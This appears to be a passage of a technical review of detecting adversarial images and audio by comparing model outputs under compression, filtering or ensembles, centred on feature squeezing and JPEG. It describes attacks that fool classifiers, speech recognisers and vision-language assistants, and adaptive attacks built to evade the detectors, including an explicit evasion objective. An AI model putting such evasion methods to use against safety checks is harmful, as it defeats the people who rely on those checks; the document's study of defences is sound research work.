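# Detecting adversarial audio and images with compression, filtering and model ensembles: reported precision and its limits

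## How comparing a model's outputs can reveal an adversarial input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. To a person, the changed image or recording seems the same or nearly the same as the original. Many proposed defences retrain the model, but the detectors covered here leave it unchanged and check its outputs for signs of tampering. They run the model on both the input and a compressed or filtered copy, or give the same input to a second model, and flag the input if the two outputs differ too much.

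The best-known image case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, by shifting the photograph's colour values by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the original image as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

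Such a small change can have a large effect because the attacker chooses the direction in which each colour value moves. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error, which shows whether raising or lowering each value makes the error worse, and moves every value one small step in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a single linear unit that multiplies n input values by n weights and adds the results. If the weights have average size m and each input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so steps of 0.007 increase the sum by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the sum by around 3 times the average weight size.

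Attacks on speech recognition are more alarming because the attacker can choose the transcript. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. For every transcript, they found a quiet noise that made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech produce it exactly. On average the noise was 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe a clip of classical music as a sentence, or speech as silence. The conditions favoured the attacker, since Carlini and Wagner had the model's parameters and fed it the sound files directly, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

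Altered images can still fool newer models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports how GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to altered images submitted through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described one altered image of a panda as a dog.

### What the attacker wants, and how much the attacker may change

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output, such as "gibbon" or a chosen sentence, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used randomly paired images as source and target, and its targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any budget. Untargeted attacks on speech recognition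 are usually of little use. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker gains almost nothing when "test sentence" is transcribed as "test sentense".

An experiment also has to limit how far the attacker may go, or the attacker could simply swap in a picture of a gibbon. This limit is the perturbation budget, and researchers usually state it in one of three distances:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ between the original and the altered image, however large each difference is.
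- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and it can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker on an L-infinity budget may alter every pixel up to that limit.

The choice affects how the altered image looks. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran two related attacks on small colour photographs in *Feature Squeezing*. The L-infinity version altered 99% of the pixels on average, by no more than about 1% of the brightness range. The L0 version altered 2% of the pixels, by as much as 65% of the range. The first looks like a faint haze and the second like scattered bright specks, and a filter that removes one may have no effect on the other. For sound, researchers mostly use L-infinity on the waveform, which the decibel figure above measures.

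Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these distances matches human perception exactly. Changes described as "imperceptible" are often visible. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), human viewers judged about a third of the images altered with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 256 to be perturbed.

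### Why the outputs should differ

All these detectors rest on the hypothesis that an adversarial perturbation should be fragile, because the attacker has fitted it to one exact input and one model. If so, compressing the input slightly or changing the model should change the wrong output. A benign input should keep its label, because the features that identify a panda, for example, survive mild compression and most competent models detect them. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) state nearly the same hypothesis for speech. They add that the transformation introduces its own small disturbance into the signal, which can swamp the attacker's.

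Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this fragility directly in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*. They slid a dark square across small photographs and recorded a classifier's probabilities at every position. They then averaged the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how undecided the classifier was. Adversarial images had clearly higher averages than the originals across nine attacks. When the measure was used as a detector, its accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5% in the best. Guessing would score 50% with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so 62% is a weak result.

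Two facts count against the hypothesis, at least in its simple form. First, if random steps shift the linear unit's sum by 3 and the attacker's steps shift it by 1,050, adding random noise to the adversarial image will hardly undo the attack. Something else must make the perturbation fragile. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small push in any of many directions changes the label. This is plausible if the attacker stops as soon as the label flips, but less so if the attacker keeps going. Second, Carlini and Wagner deliberately built high-confidence examples, well past the boundary, and found that they carried over from an undefended model to a defended one.

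Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model misleads others too. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same example. The three assistants that identified a dog in the image came from three companies, but a detector that compared their answers would have found nothing wrong because the answers agreed.

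So adversarial inputs tend to be fragile, but how fragile they are depends on the attack. One has to measure this for each transformation or pair of models.

### The rule and its two distances

Write f for the model, g for the transformation (a blur, say, or a compression format), x for the input and t for the threshold. A transformation detector flags x if

d(f(x), f(g(x))) > t

where d is some measure of how far apart two outputs are. A detector based on ensemble disagreement uses two models, f1 and f2, and flags x if

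d(f1(x), f2(x)) > t.

The outputs can be of different types, as long as they can be checked against each other. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of different perception models on the same image from an automated vehicle's camera, and treats inconsistency between them as a sign of an attack.

For an image classifier, f(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each class, adding up to 1. Xu and colleagues compare two such lists by their L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each class. The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 2, its maximum, if each list puts all its probability on a different class. Half the L1 distance is the amount of probability that has moved from some classes to others.

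Here is a case with three classes and invented numbers.

| Input | Version | Panda | Gibbon | Dog | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| Benign | compressed | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | original | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | |
| Adversarial | compressed | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1.40 |

The differences for the benign picture are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, which sum to 0.08. The differences for the adversarial picture are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.05, which sum to 1.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector passes the benign picture and flags the adversarial one.

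Speech recognisers return text, so d must compare two transcripts. Hussain and colleagues use the character error rate, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It ranges from 0 to 1. "Test sentence" and "test sentense" differ by one substitution in 13 characters, a rate of 0.08. Any threshold should allow differences this small, because compression also causes them in benign recordings. Hussain and colleagues found untargeted perturbations harder to detect than targeted ones, because an untargeted perturbation garbles the original transcript instead of replacing it with a very different phrase.

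Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign training images, choosing the value that no more than 5% of them exceed. For their accuracy figures, Hussain and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates benign from adversarial inputs in a small set containing both. This assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the set.

### Detecting an attack is not the same as undoing it

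In the table above, compression exposed the attack and also restored the correct label, "panda". Detection doesn't require this recovery. Suppose the compressed copy had instead scored 0.45 for panda, 0.50 for gibbon and 0.05 for dog. The label would still be wrong, but the L1 distance would be 0.84, large enough for the detector to flag the input.

Hussain and colleagues give a speech example in which one transformation recovers the original sentence and another only exposes the attack. The speaker says "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and the attacker's noise changes the transcript to "browse to evil dot com". Compressing the audio to a mel spectrogram, a representation modelled on human hearing, restores the original sentence with one letter missing. A filter that turns down high and low frequencies instead produces "srown to withe cot gom". This differs from the attacked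 transcript by ten edits over 22 characters, a rate of 0.45, which is easily enough to flag the input, but the original sentence can't be reconstructed from it.

The gap also appears in models that reason in writing. *Pushing the Frontier* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 marked the centre of an altered image as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target. An alarm is useful only if the system around the model has a safe response to it. The system might refuse the command or ask the user to repeat it. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that flies back to base.

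### Counting hits and false alarms

Almost every figure that researchers report for these detectors comes from a table with four counts. Take an invented test with 200 adversarial and 200 benign inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 170 | 30 |
| Benign | 10 | 190 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, here 170 of 180, or 94.4%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.895. Precision and F1 depend on what share of the inputs were adversarial, because they use both rows of the table, while recall and the false positive rate each use only one.

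All four numbers are for one threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The table gives only one point on the curve, and connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines would give an area of 0.90. A poor detector can still have a high AUC, because the AUC includes thresholds that raise too many false alarms to be usable.

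Recall also depends on whether failed attacks are counted. Some attempted attacks don't mislead the model, and compressing them changes its output little. Xu and colleagues exclude these failures from their main detection rate and report them separately. Counting them as missed attacks would lower the same detector's recall.

### What the attacker knows

A static attacker targets the model without knowing that there is a detector, but may know everything about the model, including its parameters. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and designs the input to pass it. That input must make the model's output wrong while keeping d at or below t.

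Hussain and colleagues write the adaptive attack on a speech detector as one minimisation. With δ for the perturbation, τ for the phrase the attacker wants and ℓ for the model's distance from producing that phrase, the attacker looks for the δ that makes

c·|δ|² + c1·ℓ(x + δ, τ) + c2·ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

as small as possible while staying within the budget. The first term keeps the noise quiet. The second pulls the transcript of the recording towards τ, and the third pulls the transcript of the transformed copy towards the same phrase, so that the two agree and the detector stays silent. The weights c, c1 and c2 set the balance, and with c2 at zero the attacker is static again. Whether a quiet enough δ exists depends on g.

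Hussain and colleagues say that a defence tested only against static attackers offers "bare-minimum security". Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that retrains the model on the softened outputs of a first one, supports their point. It cut the success rate of the attacks of its day from 95% to 0.5%, but this was because those attacks were weak. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner wrote three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

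## Feature squeezing: reduced colour depth and smoothing for images

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2018, is one of the best-known transformation detectors for images. An image file holds far more detail than a classifier needs. People can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white as easily as in 256 shades of grey, but the extra shades give an attacker many more changes to choose from. Feature squeezing discards some of this detail and compares the classifier's outputs on the original and the squeezed copy.

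Feature squeezing was tested on three standard image collections. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as ships and trucks. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 224 pixels square for the tests. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three, and much of the later argument is about whether results for digits also hold for photographs.

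### Three squeezers and the changes they remove

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to a coarser scale. For i bits, it scales the values to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by 2^i − 1, rounds to whole numbers and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, values below 0.5 become black and values above it become white. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 then has no effect on pixels that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, and most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white.

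Rounding works less cleanly on colour photographs because their values are spread over the whole range. Four bits leave 16 levels per colour channel, each 17 steps apart on the original 256-level scale. If the attacker raises every value by 3 steps, rounding erases the change for about 14 values in 17 and enlarges it to 17 steps for the other 3. The average shift over many pixels is still 3 steps, so a linear unit's output would change by roughly as much as it would without rounding. When four-bit rounding does undo an attack on a photograph, the more likely reason is that rounding adds coarse errors of its own, which disrupt a finely tuned perturbation.

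Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. If one pixel in a patch of sky is black, the median is still the colour of the sky, so the black pixel disappears. The filter mostly preserves edges between objects. It works well against L0 attacks, whose scattered specks resemble the "salt-and-pepper" noise that photographers use median filters to remove.

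Non-local means replaces each small patch of an image with a weighted average of similar patches from a larger search area, instead of averaging adjacent pixels. If the noise differs from patch to patch and averages to zero, it cancels out, while the shared pattern remains. Xu and colleagues write "11-3-4" for a search area of 11 by 11 pixels, patches of 3 by 3 pixels and a filter strength of 4.

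They first checked how often the classifier labelled attacked images correctly after squeezing. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, one for each distance metric. Each attack targeted the class listed after the correct one.

| Squeezer | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L0 attack | Benign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.84% |
| Bit depth, 4 bits | 69% | 84% | 7% | 93.11% |
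| Median, 2 × 2 | 84% | 87% | 88% | 89.29% |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 80% | 84% | 11% | 91.18% |

Rounding and non-local means do little against the L0 attack, because changes spanning most of the brightness range survive both. The median filter works against all three attacks but lowers accuracy on benign images by more than five points. The difference between attacks is larger on MNIST, where one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on the L-infinity attack and left it at 0% on the L0 attack.

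Xu and colleagues advise against classifying only the squeezed image and ignoring the original. An attacker who knows of the one-bit filter can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a blank grey square, but after rounding the classifier receives any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Comparing the classifier's outputs for the original and squeezed images should easily expose the attack, since the classifier is unlikely to give the grey square and the picture the same probabilities.

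### The joint score and its threshold

No squeezer covers every attack, and a defender seldom knows which attack is coming. Xu and colleagues therefore run several squeezers g1, g2 and so on, and keep the largest distance:

score(x) = max( ‖f(x) − f(g1(x))‖₁ , ‖f(x) − f(g2(x))‖₁ , … )

The bars ‖ ‖₁ stand for the L1 distance. Taking the maximum is based on the assumption that the squeezer best suited to the attack will produce the highest score. But a benign image then gets the score of whichever squeezer damages it most. Each squeezer also requires one more run of the classifier.

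In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a single median filter and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on equal numbers of benign and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 20.3% of the benign images. They blamed the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of benign images and so gave unstable answers when the image changed at all. In a paper a few months later, they used a better classifier and set the threshold from benign images alone, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it, reasoning that real traffic is mostly benign.

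The 5% rule produced very different thresholds: 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet. Half the threshold is the share of probability that must move between classes before the detector flags an image, which is about 0.15% for an MNIST digit but 57% for a CIFAR-10 image. Squeezing can therefore change a CIFAR-10 image's label without the detector flagging it. If the classifier gives "ship" 0.78 and "truck" 0.22 on the original, and the reverse on the squeezed copy, the distance is 1.12, which is below the threshold. A lower threshold would flag too many harmless photographs, because squeezing often changes the classifier's output on those as well.

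Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers on each dataset and reported the one that did best across all the attacks. The recall figures are therefore probably somewhat inflated, even though the researchers set the detection threshold without using attacks.

### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified test images from each collection and ran eleven attacks on them:

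- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack behind the panda image.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step many times at a smaller size.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that crosses a class boundary.
- JSMA changes the few pixels with the most influence on the output.
- Carlini and Wagner's attacks (CW) come in L-infinity, L2 and L0 versions.

FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the three CW attacks were each run twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class the model rated least likely. DeepFool was left out for MNIST because its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA was left out for ImageNet because the computer ran out of memory. With an equal number of benign images added, the sets contained 2,000 images for MNIST, 2,200 for CIFAR-10 and 1,800 for ImageNet. Half of each set was used to set the threshold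 and the other half to test it.

| Collection | Squeezers | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, 2 × 2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

Recall here excludes failed attacks, of which the detector flagged 20% to 25%. On ImageNet the false positive rate was well above its 5% target, which isn't surprising because the threshold depends on the about 22 highest-scoring images out of roughly 450 benign ones.

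The joint detector's recall differs greatly between attacks, which the overall figure doesn't show. The table below gives the recall for each attack. Where there are two figures, the left is for attacks targeting the next class and the right for attacks targeting the least likely class.

| Attack | Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
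| BIM | L-infinity | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| CW | L-infinity | 100% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% | 97.9% / 100% |
| DeepFool | L2 | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW | L2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91.5% / 100% |
| CW | L0 | 91.1% / 93.8% | 98.1% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% |
| JSMA | L0 | 100% / 100% | 83.7% / 88.5% | – |

On CIFAR-10, six of the eleven attacks are versions of CW, and the detector caught nearly all of those images. It caught an average of 65% for the other five attacks, and only 20.8% for FGSM. The overall rate of 84.53% therefore depends largely on which attacks were tested. Each attack's rate is based on only about 50 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 20.8% and 100% is too large to be chance.

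FGSM, the crudest attack, is oddly the hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes, which their squeezers are less able to remove. That fits FGSM but not BIM, whose changes on CIFAR-10 were smaller than those of the L-infinity CW attack by both measures (a mean L-infinity of 0.008 against 0.012 to 0.014, and a mean L2 of 0.368 against 0.446 to 0.527). I suspect no single measure of size will explain the difference in detection; how the attacks stop is a more promising explanation.

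<br>

CW searches for the smallest change that reaches a set level of confidence, so it ends close to that level. BIM keeps raising the error until it has used its whole budget, so it may end too far past the class boundary for squeezing to restore the original label.

Recall also drops when the detector is set to raise fewer false alarms. To compare their detector with MagNet, which filters images through a trained neural network, Xu and colleagues lowered its false positive rates to match MagNet's. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 61.88% of successful attacks and MagNet caught 50.46%. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.40%, feature squeezing caught 78.75% and MagNet caught 95.61%.

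Feature squeezing performed less well in later tests by other researchers. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that compared many detectors experimentally, found it effective on MNIST but medium to poor on the other datasets. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, its average recall was 35.07% at a false positive rate of 5.1%. It detected 93% of the JSMA images but only 10% of those from an iterative L-infinity attack that could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

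### An attack built around the squeezers

The attackers described so far were all static. Before the conference paper appeared, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an earlier version of feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. They were testing whether several weak defences combine into a strong one, and they also broke two other combinations.

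He and colleagues started from the L2 version of CW, which looks for a misclassified image close to the original. They handled the median filter easily by treating it as part of the classifier and optimising through it. Rounding is harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. They therefore left rounding out of the gradient and checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

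To attack the joint detector, they optimised the original and the smoothed copy together. They kept only images whose joint score, with the rounded copy included, was below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST at the time. They sampled 100 images from each collection and excluded those the classifier already got wrong. The attack succeeded on all the remaining images. The table gives the mean L2 distortion it needed.

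| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit depth alone (1 bit; 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

In the CIFAR-10 column, beating rounding alone took a larger change than beating the joint detector (0.945 against 0.601). This shouldn't happen, because an image that passes the joint detector at this threshold has nearly the same probabilities before and after rounding, so it almost always beats rounding alone as well. The attack on rounding must have missed smaller changes that would have worked, which is plausible for a method that finds them by chance. All these distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs.

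An L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST is equivalent to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white, or changing every pixel by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues call this "still very small", which understates the change. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.601 spread evenly changes each colour value by less than 3 brightness levels out of 256, which few people would notice.

The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had a mean joint score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the unaltered originals. Since a lower score means a more normal image, a stricter threshold would probably have flagged benign images first. However, this detector used 3-bit rounding and a median filter, whereas the CIFAR-10 detector in the conference paper used 5-bit rounding and added non-local means.

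### The reply: a stricter threshold and a cap on changes

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it against their newer MNIST detector, which used a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 100% to 68%. Attacks targeting the next class succeeded 44% of the time, and those targeting the least likely class 24%. They attribute the drop to the stricter threshold and a different MNIST classifier.

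They then objected that the attacker could change any pixel by any amount, and that many of the resulting digits looked unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. The largest change to a single pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89 of the full range. When they clipped all changes at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% for untargeted attacks and 0% for both targeted attacks.

If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, an attacker should find it hard on MNIST to give the rounded copy the same wrong label as the unrounded image. The one-bit filter restores every pixel that began below 0.2 or above 0.8, which leaves the attacker only the few grey pixels at the edges of the strokes.

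But the cap is open to two criticisms. First, Xu and colleagues clipped the output of an attack that minimises L2, which tends to make large changes to a limited number of pixels. An attacker who had to stay within 0.3 would spread the changes out, so 0 to 1% is a lower bound on that attacker's success. Second, the cap doesn't match their own static tests. Six of the ten static attacks on MNIST (two runs each of JSMA, CW L2 and CW L0) changed single pixels by 0.66 to 1.00 on average, and Xu and colleagues counted those images as valid adversarial examples when the detector caught them. Measured by L2, the informed attacker's successful images had mean changes of 2.80, 4.14 and 4.67, all smaller than the 5.91 for the static FGSM images.

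Xu and colleagues also made the detector less predictable by drawing the rounding cutoff from a normal distribution around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. With no cap on the size of the changes, the attack's success rate fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17.0%, 16.2% and 7.6%. When the attacker adapted by optimising against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, the success rate rose again to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%. For the least likely class, the randomised detector did no better than the fixed one. The adapted attack did need larger changes, with the mean L2 rising to 3.63, 5.48 and 5.76, according to their conference slides.

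All of this concerns MNIST. Xu and colleagues say they couldn't test the detectors for colour images because they had no version of the non-local means filter that the attack code could work with. This is a serious gap, because their main argument doesn't carry over to those images. They could lower the threshold to 0.0029 on MNIST only because squeezing barely affects a benign digit. For CIFAR-10 they had to set it at 1.1402, far looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had already beaten.

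### Old attacks with stronger settings

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, strengthened existing attacks without building the detector into them. CW has a confidence setting, which fixes how far the wrong class must lead the others. Sharma and Chen raised it from the 10 used in the original tests to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10. They did the same with EAD, a variant of CW that also penalises the L1 size of the change, and raised the perturbation budget of BIM, an iterative attack. They used the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, with 100 random test images from each dataset.

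The reported success rate is the share of untargeted attacks that got past the joint detector, so the detector's recall is roughly 100% minus that rate.

| Collection | Attack | Confidence | Success | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | EAD | 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | BIM | – | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
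| CIFAR-10 | CW | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | – | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

The attacks work because a high-confidence adversarial example lies far inside the wrong class's region. Squeezing moves it slightly but leaves it in that region, so the model's probabilities before and after squeezing are almost identical. The difference falls below even a detection threshold of 0.0029, and the example goes undetected.

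Xu and colleagues tested CW on CIFAR-10 at confidence 10, but only as a targeted attack. Sharma and Chen's results agree with theirs for that attack, which had a 0% success rate at this setting. However, Sharma and Chen found that the untargeted version passed the detector 32% of the time with changes that are hard to see.

The dispute over the budget remains open for MNIST. Every successful attack in the table changed some pixels by far more than 0.3, so none of them counts by Xu and colleagues' standard. Sharma and Chen reply, in effect, that a person can still read the digits, at least in the CW and EAD images, though they concede that the BIM digits are clearly distorted. Neither side asked human viewers, which would have been the obvious way to settle the dispute.

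The CIFAR-10 result is harder to dismiss because the objects stay recognisable at a budget of 0.070, although some viewers would notice the change. That budget is about 18 brightness levels out of 256, nearly nine times what the original BIM test allowed. Targeted BIM attacks needed about 0.30 for full success, which heavily alters a colour image.

### Informed attacks on colour images

Nobody in the original exchange had tested an informed attacker on ImageNet. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) did so in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, to get a baseline for their own detector. They added a term for each squeezer to the attacker's objective, used an approximate gradient for steps such as rounding, and limited the perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 0.1 throughout. They set the detector's false positive rate at 10%, twice what Xu and colleagues had aimed for, and a higher rate makes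 detection easier.

Feature squeezing caught 89.2% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 73.7% on ImageNet when attackers were static. Against informed attackers, it caught between 0.8% and 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.2% on ImageNet. Flagging 10% of images at random would have caught more. Yu and colleagues stood to benefit if feature squeezing, their baseline, performed poorly, and they admit that a budget of 0.1 often leaves visible distortion. Still, unlike the clipped MNIST attack, this attack was designed for its budget from the start.

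They also confirm the point about stronger settings. On ImageNet, against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.1 cut recall on CW from 33.6% to 2.0%. Recall on a gradient attack similar to BIM fell less, from 75.8% to 67.2%.

Xu and colleagues had reasonable evidence for their MNIST detector with changes capped at 0.3, though a better-designed attack might have weakened that evidence. They had no comparable evidence for colour images, and the later tests counted against their colour detectors. It is still uncertain how small an informed attacker can keep the changes while evading the exact colour detectors in the conference paper, but the low distortions that He and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 suggest that they can be quite small.

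### Feature squeezing as a baseline

Researchers now use feature squeezing mainly as a baseline for new detectors, and the recall figures from 2018 are mostly of historical interest. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it as one of the best-established detectors that rely on filtering, but says that such methods apply only to image classifiers and that attackers can design around them. *KoALA* (2025) compared a new detector with feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2 brightness levels, and found that feature squeezing's recall was unstable, with low values for FGSM and CW. The original results also showed low recall on FGSM, but not on CW. The classifier, the budget and the attack settings could each explain the difference.

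The results of such comparisons can depend on which version of feature squeezing the researchers ran. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2 × 2 median filter, without bit-depth reduction or non-local means, and sets the threshold to give a 20% false positive rate on the training images. This setup is closer to the short note of May 2017 than to the joint detector.

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that answer questions about images. It grades the model's answer against the correct one before and after the image is transformed, and uses the change in grade as its score. Researchers can compute this score on a benchmark, but a deployed system couldn't, because it would already need to know the correct answer.

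## JPEG compression and noise filters for images

JPEG, the common file format for photographs, rounds the amounts of coarse and fine pattern in each small patch of the image, whereas feature squeezing rounds the pixel values themselves. JPEG compression is also very fast. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) compressed 50,000 photographs in 107 seconds on a desktop computer, at least 14 times as fast as a median filter. Most of the early experiments with JPEG measured whether compression restores the correct label, so their figures can't be read as detection rates.

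### How JPEG rounds an image

JPEG first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and stores the colour channels at a lower resolution because people see colour detail less sharply. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a flat patch to a fine chequerboard. The weight of each pattern is called its coefficient. JPEG divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number. Opening the file multiplies the whole numbers by the same step sizes. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and grow as the user lowers the quality setting from 100 towards 1.

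Here is one row of eight coefficients, from coarse to fine, with invented values and step sizes.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 36 | 50 | 64 | 80 |
| Benign image | 212 | −47 | 31 | 14 | −9 | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| Benign, after JPEG | 210 | −48 | 32 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's change | +2 | −2 | +4 | −3 | +6 | −7 | +8 | −8 |
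| Attacked image | 214 | −49 | 35 | 11 | −3 | −1 | 11 | −10 |
| Attacked, after JPEG | 210 | −48 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the eight changes disappear. The fourth grows from 3 to 24, because 14 is above the rounding threshold of 12 and becomes 24, while 11 is below it and becomes 0.

JPEG most reliably removes changes to fine patterns. In a benign photograph, the coefficients for these patterns are mostly close to zero, in the middle of a wide rounding interval, so an attacker would have to push the last one past 40 for the change to survive. Bit-depth reduction lacks this advantage on photographs. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) also concludes that compression helps mainly because it suppresses fine detail. In its tests, JPEG2000, a later format, restored more accuracy than JPEG, especially at high compression.

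By the same arithmetic, JPEG should stop working once the attacker's changes are large enough. The cosine transform preserves L2 distance. Changing all 64 pixels of a block by one brightness level gives an L2 distance of 8, which is about 1 per coefficient if spread evenly over the 64 coefficients. Changing every pixel by 10 levels changes a typical coefficient by about 10, and many of those changes will cross a rounding boundary. An attacker loses even less of the change by putting it into coarse patterns, where the rounding steps are small.

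### How much accuracy compression restores

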